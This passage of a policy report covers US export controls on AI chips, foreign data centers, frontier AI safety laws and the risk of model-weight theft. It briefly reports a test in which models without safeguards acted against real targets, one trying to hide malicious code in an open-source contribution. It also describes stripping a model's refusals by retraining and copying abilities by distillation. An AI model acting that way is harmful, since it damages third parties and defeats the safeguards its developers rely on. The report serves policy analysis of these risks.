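A rough calculation shows why fines alone may not make a seller careful. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose that a seller would make $60 million in profit on a suspicious $100 million order, and the largest possible fine is $200 million. The expected fine exceeds the profit only if:

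chance of being fined > 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

Violators risk prison, the loss of export rights and bad publicity as well as fines. But many of the controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. The regulations count deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, though officials have to prove that the seller did so. A seller that asks few questions is therefore less likely to be fined than one that finds a problem and ships anyway.

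The evidence therefore supports the suspicion that Nvidia's commercial interest weakened its checks, though it doesn't show that anyone at Nvidia knew of a particular smuggled shipment. It also makes the company's statement about the 50,000 chips hard to rely on, so someone without a stake in the sales should have done the second count.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts the legal route by requiring a license for chips bound for foreign data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. At about 15,800 TPP for an H100, the threshold is:

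12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

If all of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were H100s, they would come to almost 180 times that amount.

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Rule used to define an advanced model. A Chinese developer therefore can't train a leading model at a single site under the threshold. It could still run a model for many customers, or retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, because both take far less compute.

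Only linked data centers count together, so a company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator needing a license. The company could use all 7,000 chips to serve users, but the sites might count as linked if it connected them for a single training run.

The license requirement can also apply after chips are delivered. If a data center in Brazil buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to a party that had no role in the original sale. G42, which can buy chips without a license, also appears to need one to rent that much compute to Chinese companies. For data centers that already served such customers, the 90-day deadline falls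 on February 17, 2027.

BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could still allow some Chinese companies to rent ordinary cloud services. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended a similar approach in 2025 to keep Chinese companies dependent on foreign clouds. If BIS refuses nearly all applications, Chinese companies will have more reason to smuggle chips or buy Huawei's.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can train a chatbot or help plan a cyberattack. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 chips for recommendations and use some for something else, and only the data center's operator could notice.

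*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American companies in Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS added because of their diversion risk can still receive chips without a license if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption doesn't lift the restriction on renting, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still has to watch how much it rents to Chinese customers.

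Ownership can be hard to determine even for companies with American addresses. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found in November 2026 that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. A sale within the United States is not an export, so the new restriction on renting would not appear to cover chips that such companies keep in California.

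The rule also narrows the ways a chip factory can show that chips it makes for a designer in a country facing a license requirement are not advanced AI chips. This should make it harder for a front company to order chips for Huawei, which was one of Senator Warren's worries when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

BIS has to enforce the rule but says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Four months earlier, the head of BIS had expressed doubt about the value of more regulation. The rule's legal basis may also face a challenge. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals contestable, and BIS had said since 2009 that its regulations did not cover cloud computing. Nvidia supports a law that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

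### What each kind of check can detect

Officials and sellers have several ways to check a site, but none covers both smuggling and renting.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an order with the buyer's business and power supply | Orders too large for the stated use | A real data center with hidden customers |
| Seller's audit | Chips missing from the site | Problems that the seller would rather not find |
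| Government end-use visit | Missing chips and false addresses | Anything that happens before or after the visit |
| Location software | Chips that have moved or stopped responding | Who is using a chip that hasn't moved |
| Checks on customers and owners | Chinese companies that rent openly | Front companies and hidden loans |
| Monitoring of computing loads | Large training runs | What the finished model can do |

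On an end-use visit, an official goes to the buyer's site to check that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. Inspectors have to compare serial numbers as well as count boxes. Records from US smuggling cases describe relabeled goods and companies that looked legitimate, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Even an inspector who found all of Megaspeed's servers could not tell by looking whether Alibaba was training a model on them.

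Location software would make visits more useful by showing inspectors where to go. The method that Burga describes uses signal timing to limit how far away a chip can be. In optical fiber, a signal travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in southern Malaysia gets a chip's reply within five milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within about 500 kilometers. It cannot be in China, which is more than 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can also cause one.

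Nvidia's version, called Fleet Intelligence, is a small program on the customer's servers that reports the number, health and integrity of the chips. It combines those reports with signal delays to estimate where the chips are. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as an optional tool for large cloud companies to manage their equipment. On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's hearing, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (relatively new companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

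If a neocloud's chips disappear from the system, Nvidia will have reason to investigate within days rather than years. But Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips in November, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The new requirement also doesn't cover foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as a trading company that says it wants servers for its own use. And Nvidia's announcement describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their chips for BIS audits, not as a way for BIS to monitor them continuously.

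Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites, to follow the new remote-access rule worldwide, and to hire a chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board. Reporting to the board should help if the officer wants to stop a large sale. None of these measures gives an outsider the power to check Nvidia's findings.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks compulsory by requiring security mechanisms and location verification in advanced AI chips, according to Vietnam Star. A legal requirement would cover buyers that Nvidia's program leaves out and stop rival chipmakers from winning customers by skipping the checks.

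Some lawmakers wanted to go further and make it possible to disable chips remotely. Nvidia objected in August 2025 that such a switch would also give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The objection is serious because anyone who stole the controls could shut down hospitals and banks in many countries at once. It is much weaker against location checks, which don't have to give anyone the power to switch a chip off.

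Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and back doors. Other governments may share some of their unease about chips that send information to an American company. Location checks cost little to run, but they could give a buyer that values independence a reason to choose Huawei. That effect should be small for a large data center, because Huawei can't supply enough chips for one, but bigger for a ministry that wants a few hundred.

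### Can BIS punish a breach?

BIS now has to review licenses for five more countries, judge which data centers serve Chinese companies, and follow up on exporters' reports. Its $122 million enforcement budget must cover all kinds of controlled goods and is less than 3% of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia chips. Kessler has asked Congress to more than double the budget. Automatic location checks would help BIS do more with the money it has, but people would still have to investigate missing chips.

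Once BIS has a case, it can impose strong penalties. It can refuse future licenses and put a company on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia told its data centers to comply within days, while Singapore said it was studying the details. These governments have a lot to lose because their data center industries depend on American chips.

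The threat works less well against a company that exists only to move chips. A firm like OBON can close, and its owners can start another under a different name. Penalties also come slowly. Megaspeed began importing chips in 2023, and at the end of 2026 investigators still had not publicly determined whether any went to China. If AI chips need replacing after three to five years, a smuggler can get most of the use out of them before anyone acts.

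Large buyers that want to stay in business, such as G42, Humain or an American cloud company, are easier to punish because they will need more chips. Detecting their violations is harder than punishing them, especially for conditions on something other than the chips' location. A check of the racks can reveal a missing server, but an exporter would need access to a data center's records to find out that it had stopped screening its customers or let someone copy a model's weights.

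## Training frontier models in third countries and which safety laws reach them

Export conditions rarely cover what models trained at a foreign data center can do, so any duty to test those models has to come from a safety law or the developer's own promises. Whether such a duty exists depends on where the chips are, who controls them, and whose law binds the developer. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi on Oracle-run servers, the chips would be in the United Arab Emirates under an American cloud company's control, while California's safety law would apply to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco.

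### Where the compute is

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the US research group Epoch AI, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including chips they keep abroad.

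The five largest AI data centers are all American. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to almost 1.5 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's count. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, with 473 megawatts, ranked fifth in an earlier Epoch AI count, until Meta's Prometheus site overtook it.

Limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition at home give developers reasons to consider building abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. The largest foreign plans are in the Gulf. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that G42's data center developer, Khazna, expects to deliver the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus by the end of 2026, and that Humain plans more than six gigawatts in Saudi Arabia.

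It is less clear who will use all this capacity. Officials had said OpenAI would eventually take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, but the company had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in BenLurkin's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI has also pulled back from other foreign sites.

| Site | Capacity | Owner or developer | Main tenant |
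|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia (running) | 473 MW | DayOne, a Singapore company | Not named by Epoch AI |
| First phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, announced as Stargate UAE (under construction) | 1 GW | G42 | OpenAI, but without a lease in September 2026 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus (planned) | 4 GW | G42 | American cloud companies, under the 2025 plan |
| Humain's sites, Saudi Arabia (mostly planned) | Over 6 GW | Humain | No single one; an unnamed American company has 50 MW |

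The Gulf plans total more than 11 gigawatts, while the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them American, have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Plans on this scale may never be finished. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, because its economies make up only about 2% of world output and energy costs more in the Emirates than in the United States.

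### How long a frontier training run would take

Frontier-scale training compute is the amount used to train the most advanced models. California and New York set their legal threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the AI Diffusion Rule. In November 2025, Washington approved 35,000 GB300 chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, which is enough to reach that threshold.

NVIDIA lists a speed of 360 × 10^15 operations a second, on 16-bit numbers, for a rack of 72 GB300s. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications, according to a footnote in Bitdeer's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a cloud company's copy of the specifications. Developers usually can't use the shortcut in training, which halves the speed to about 2.5 × 10^15 per chip. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a realistic run might achieve 35% of that:

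35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 3.06 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (3.06 × 10^19) ≈ 3.3 million seconds ≈ 38 days

With 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, the same run could take about 19 days.

The largest training runs, however, are moving well beyond 10^26. G42's first order of 35,000 chips is equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 17 times as much compute and could reach the threshold in a little over two days. When Epoch AI launched its data center database, it projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100s. G42's chips would need almost eight years to match a 100-day run of that size. The first order would therefore let G42 train a model that American states regulate as a frontier model, but to keep up with the leading American developers it would need something like the full one-gigawatt first phase.

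### What the safety laws cover

| Law | Threshold in operations | Time for 35,000 GB300s | Which developers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 4 days | Those that offer the model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 38 days | No express territorial limit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | 38 days | Those that develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York |

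A company that sells its model in Europe or New York can't avoid these laws by training it in Abu Dhabi. The reach of California's law is less certain. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply to conduct outside the state.

The EU act presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The American laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a report when it releases one and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Companies with annual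 revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Every three months, these companies must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

New York's law is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Before it took effect, lawmakers removed its requirement for yearly outside audits and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, but the law firm Cooley expects both laws to remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

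### An American lab in the Gulf

Most of these rules would still apply to a large American developer that trained a model in Abu Dhabi. California defines a frontier developer by the compute it uses, not by where the chips are, and a company in San Francisco would still write its safety plan and reports there. New York and the EU would regulate the model if the company offered it to their residents. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several other American developers have also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep within those limits.

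US export rules add little oversight when American developers train models in the Emirates. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's limits on such training abroad, and no public export rule requires developers to report a training run there. Chip shipments to Saudi Arabia still need licenses, so the US government could require such reports as a condition.

The host country's law applies too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host government may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes proposals by the Emirates and Saudi Arabia for "digital embassies", where foreign governments and companies could keep data and systems under their own national laws. Such an embassy could keep the host government from demanding a developer's records, but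 it would still depend on the host's power supply and police.

### A Gulf company with its own model

The laws are much weaker when the developer is G42 or Humain. If either company sold a model above the thresholds in Europe or New York, it would have to follow the same rules as OpenAI. But if it trained a model for Emirati ministries and never released it elsewhere, the EU and New York laws would not apply, and California would struggle to enforce its own. By the end of 2025, neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia had passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models.

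This case is still mostly hypothetical. Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half the EU threshold. That run could be repeated on the 35,000 chips in about a day and a half.

G42 and the institute both signed the Seoul commitments, and G42 published a safety framework in 2025. Outsiders can hold them to these promises, but no regulator can fine them for breaking them. Humain could not have signed at the summit because Saudi Arabia launched it a year later. California could regulate G42 much more easily if the company moved its headquarters there, rather than to Texas, to become a "U.S. company" before its chip approval expires in April 2027.

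American export terms do little to fill this gap. The July 2026 rule did not require G42 to test its models or report its training runs, and officials have not mentioned any such requirements for Humain.

### A tenant that modifies an open-weight model

A company can create a dangerous model without training a frontier model itself. It can download open weights, rent some chips and retrain the model to remove its refusals. Even 1,000 GB300s running for a week would perform only about 5 × 10^23 operations, or 0.5% of the American threshold.

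SB 53 counts the compute used to train the original model toward a modified model's total. But its definition of a frontier developer appears to cover only a company that itself uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Cooley advises companies that substantially modify frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them, but a tenant using far less compute than that should fall well outside. New York's original law also covered models made by distillation, in which a model is trained on a frontier model's outputs, but the amended law doesn't.

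Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold is over 60 times the compute in the tenant's week of work. The new US rule on remote access wouldn't apply unless the site served enough Chinese customers. The data center's contract or the model's license might forbid harmful uses, but these frontier laws wouldn't require anyone to test the modified model. This is the largest of the three gaps, and it also exists inside the United States.

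### The attacks on Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, a day after American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Brookings, the drones caused structural damage, cut power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf were disrupted for more than a day. In April, an Iranian general threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed satellite images of the site. In July, Iran claimed missile strikes on two Amazon data centers in Bahrain, and satellite images then showed damage there.

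Epoch AI points out that the sites Iran hit in March were ordinary cloud data centers, not AI clusters. Two of them were still mostly offline in mid-September. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, at $30 billion, is a more valuable target, and it is near an air base that hosts American troops.

Emirati officials are considering splitting the rest of the campus into sites around the country, with some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They also plan air defenses. A company that sells blast-proof panels told Fattah and colleagues that features such as perimeter walls and server protection add about 5% to 7% to a data center's cost. That would add $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion to the cost of the first phase, not including missile interceptors. Brookings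 doubts that such measures would reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks observers were wrong to declare the end of the Gulf's AI ambitions. He argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that Iran failed in its aim. Khazna also says customer demand hasn't slowed. OpenAI's lack of a lease suggests more caution, but the company has also retreated from other foreign sites, so the war may not be the only reason.

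For developers, the danger is a stronger argument against training in the Gulf than against serving users there. A chatbot answers faster from a nearby data center, but Brookings notes that training depends far less on location. Developers can save copies of a half-trained model elsewhere, which gives thieves another target, but they can't quickly replace tens of thousands of chips.

The war could also affect who uses the chips. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". G42 would have good reason to fill those servers with its own training runs or with smaller tenants. If it did, safety laws would cover less of the work at the site than if OpenAI were using the servers.

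### Could governments still limit or inspect training?

Governments may one day agree to cap the size of training runs, or to let inspectors check that developers have tested their models. Inspectors would need to find every large cluster and learn what it was computing. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them could cover most of it. If more countries host large clusters, more governments would have to consent to inspections, and any that refused could attract developers who wanted to avoid the limits.

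CFR called the 2025 Gulf deals the most significant spread of AI capabilities outside the United States and China up to that point. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* describes the policy as almost impossible to reverse, because adversaries can more easily acquire the technology once it is abroad. It would also be hard for governments to limit training later, because they couldn't easily get the chips back.

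Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them in satellite images by their cooling equipment and can estimate their capacity, but the images can't show whether the chips are training a model or running one. Dispersed and underground sites would be harder to count, although they would still have to release heat. Inspectors would also have to check whether fast links let several small sites train one large model.

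Supporters of American-owned sites abroad can reply that ownership matters more than location. Washington can demand records from Oracle or Microsoft about a cluster in Abu Dhabi. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so inspectors could start at their head offices. If the Gulf states built with Chinese chips instead, Washington would have no such access.

China can't yet offer that alternative at scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, about as much as G42's 35,000 chips. A US refusal would probably have kept the largest training runs out of the Gulf for several years.

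The ownership argument is more convincing, but only for sites that American companies run, and it depends on Washington having a system of oversight to extend. Neither California nor New York requires outside audits, and President Biden's order asking for information on foreign training runs lasted only until January 2025. CSIS argues that the United States gives up some of its influence over how countries govern the technology when it moves AI infrastructure abroad.

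Washington could regain some of it by requiring every buyer of a large number of chips to report training runs above 10^26 operations and let inspectors see the records. The requirement would apply to G42, Humain and Oracle. It would be easiest to add to Humain's next licenses or to the renewal G42 needs by April 2027.

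## The risk of model theft from foreign data centers

A developer that trains or runs a closed model in Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of the weights there. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that even servers that only answer users' requests hold the weights, so an attacker who takes over one can do severe damage.

### What a thief gains

A thief who has the weights avoids the developer's filters and account monitoring. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but the public version, Fable 5, has broader filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's report. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 with no filters. The thief could also train away the model's refusals, as users of open-weight models can.

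Running a stolen model is cheap. In its main study of weight theft, the US research organization RAND (2024) estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (word fragments). At that price, a billion tokens would cost under $5,000, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A one-terabyte model barely fits in the memory of a standard server with eight H200 chips. Such a server has about a hundredth of the computing power that triggers the November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese companies.

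In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, including Mythos 5 with its safeguards removed. In ten runs the models acted against real targets, and one tried to hide malicious code in a contribution to an open-source project. The test gives some idea of what a model can do without its safeguards, and a thief could direct such attacks deliberately.

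The blogger who reviewed Anthropic's report thinks GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, stealing Mythos 5 would add little to what anyone can already download. But the newest closed models, which a thief would want most, are usually more capable than the open ones.

### Distillation and stolen research

Distillation, or training a new model on another's answers, lets competitors copy some of a model's abilities without entering a data center. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* reports that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to look like heavy ordinary use. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but it can have some of the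 same dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

Anthropic now shortens or paraphrases some of the text its models produce while working, which makes their output less useful for training. It calls these defenses "not yet highly robust". Of the operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, only one, a distillation case, involved misuse of its Fable- or Mythos-class models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

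Guards and encryption at a data center in Abu Dhabi would not stop distillation. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as other ways of obtaining a model's abilities are blocked, so better defenses against distillation could lead to more attempts to steal weights from the data center.

Spies may also want research insights, the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Insights are most exposed where the researchers work, because an engineer can reveal one in conversation. A terabyte of weights has to be copied from a computer that holds it, so weights are exposed wherever the model runs. These risks overlap somewhat, since a training site also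 holds code, and stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Four categories are mostly digital: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are eavesdropping, physical access, tampering through suppliers, recruiting or pressuring insiders, and attacks specific to AI. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their skills and resources, and defined a security level to withstand each class.

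| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, four layers |
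| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A site also has to defend against every category of attack, because excellent software won't protect it from a bribed engineer.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about what it would take to stop a state. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top intelligence agency. They also disagreed more about eavesdropping, physical access, suppliers and insiders than about digital attacks. Moving a site abroad affects those categories most, so RAND's scale is an especially rough guide to foreign data centers.

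In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed an SL5 design for sites that only run models, and argued that companies could build it with proven technology. SL5 for training is further away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements written for a nonprofit task force that wants leading labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The requirements assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

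### What changes when the site is abroad

A foreign spy agency that wants model weights from a data center in Virginia has to hack in or get people past the guards without American police noticing. If the data center is in Abu Dhabi, the police work for the host government, which could also seize the whole site. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state stealing in secret, and warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect where intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. Limits on outgoing data don't help against someone who walks out with the drives, but encryption does if the keys are stored elsewhere.

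Vetting staff is also harder abroad. Under the draft SL5 standard, only people with the highest clearance may enter the secure area unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Investigators would interview candidates and their references. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that private companies can do this well enough even for American employees. Most workers in the Emirates are foreigners, so an employer there would need records from many countries. The host government could help, but that would give it influence over who gets in.

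A treaty can limit the host government's legal power to demand data, as in the digital embassies that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have proposed. Estonia keeps copies of its population and land registers in a Luxembourg data center under a 2017 agreement that gives them embassy-like protections, and Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to attract similar arrangements, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*. Such a treaty forbids the host government to enter the data center but can't physically stop it. The weights of a leading model would also be a far more tempting target than a land register.

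The building can be a weakness. The draft standard calls for secure rooms without gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling, and for shielding against signals that leak from the equipment. A developer that rents space in a finished building has to trust the contractors who built it. The equipment inside is also a risk. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. Location matters less for this risk, because Western data centers also depend on some Chinese-made components.

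American officials also have less power to investigate abroad. The FBI can search a data center in Virginia with a warrant, but it would need the host's cooperation to search one in Abu Dhabi. Export terms could include a right to inspect, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, but the July 2026 rule on the Emirates did not require G42 to allow inspections. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes the rules at home as a set of overlapping measures, with no single framework for data centers.

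The US government might not learn of a theft. IAPS reports that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the hacker had acted alone. A foreign operator would have even more reason not to report a breach if its chip supply depended on a good security record.

### Who runs the site and what it does

Brookings expects the risk to vary with the operator, the host country and the kind of work at the site.

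| Site abroad | What a thief could take | Who controls daily access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training site run by an American company | Weights, copies saved during training, some research code | The American company | Local staff and orders from the host government |
| Training site run by a local partner | The same | The partner | The partner may answer to the host government |
| Site that only runs models | Weights, but little or no training code | Either | The full weights are still there |

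An American operator can apply its own security rules and fire people who break them, but the developer may still depend on another company's staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud provider. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate spies, but Habryka doubts that it could stop Amazon, Google or Microsoft from stealing its weights if their executives ordered it.

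Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applies the same protections at all its cloud sites. Another Anthropic employee said the threat was outside the policy's scope and doubted that any of the three companies would try. Habryka also thought a theft unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A public American company that stole a customer's weights would face prosecution and lose other customers.

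Those deterrents are weaker for a partner such as G42, whose chairman is also the Emirates' national security adviser. If the Emirati government wanted a tenant's model weights, the tenant could not count on G42 to resist. G42 has a strong reason to protect the weights because it wants more American chips and tenants, but that would matter less if relations between the Emirates and Washington broke down.

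Sites that only run models have less to steal and need fewer engineers. They also don't store the copies of a model that developers save during training, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes as portable. Such sites mostly need to send out answers, so the operator can block almost all other outgoing data. That makes them easier to defend, but a successful thief would still get the finished model.

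### What labs claim and what a Gulf site would need

No leading lab claims it can stop a determined state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it designed its protections to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminals and corporate spies, but it excluded states that target the company specifically and insiders with access to systems that process the weights. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic's claim falls short of that level there.

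In its August report, Anthropic still excluded those attackers and said that no frontier developer could currently stop them. It expected stopping them to get harder as it used more computing providers, some with less mature security. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic gives the same protection to an unreleased model whose theft he thinks would be extremely bad.

A Gulf site with the weights of a leading closed model would probably attract Chinese and Russian intelligence. By RAND's definitions, it would need SL4 to withstand their routine operations and SL5 if they made it a top priority. The security terms American officials and analysts have discussed are well below SL4. FedRAMP High, the cybersecurity standard in the Diffusion Rule, is only one of dozens of measures in SL4. The contractor standard that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed belongs to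 SL3.

G42's Regulated Technology Environment has some features of the higher security levels, such as physically separate servers, but its encryption follows FIPS 140-2, an older standard than the one in the SL5 draft. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell which level the site meets.

The US government also lacks a finished security standard to put in a license. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most common security standards were not designed for AI training. For example, they are written for networks where defenders can inspect internal traffic, which may be impossible at the speeds of a training cluster. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. The law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026)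 suggests that the result may shape federal purchasing. BIS could also use it for exports.

A late standard will be of limited use, because builders can't easily add thick shielding and secure rooms to a finished data center. It is probably too late to redesign the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, but the US government could still ask for a stronger design for the rest before construction.

### Are sites at home any safer?

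Attackers also get into American systems. IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government networks, and that Chinese state-backed hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or years. Some weak points are outside data centers. *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, mentions that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key that gave access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for about two weeks, though they did not reach the weights.

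If a top spy agency can already steal a model in Virginia, a second copy in Abu Dhabi gives it little extra. But that depends on the attacker. If the two sites' defenses fail independently, the chance of losing the weights from at least one is:

1 − (1 − chance at home) × (1 − chance abroad)

Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of stealing a model from a US data center and an independent 50% chance of stealing it from a foreign one. The foreign copy raises the attacker's total chance of success to 95%. If the chance at the US site were only 5%, the foreign copy would raise the total to 52.5%. The objection that foreign copies add little risk is therefore convincing for the most capable states but not for other attackers. The clearest example is the host government, which might struggle to hack a site in Virginia but could send police to one in its own capital.

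The difference in risk between foreign and American sites will also grow if labs improve their security at home. While all sites are at about SL3, a foreign site is only somewhat more exposed. If the American sites reached SL5 and the foreign one did not, thieves would target the foreign site.

### Encryption in use

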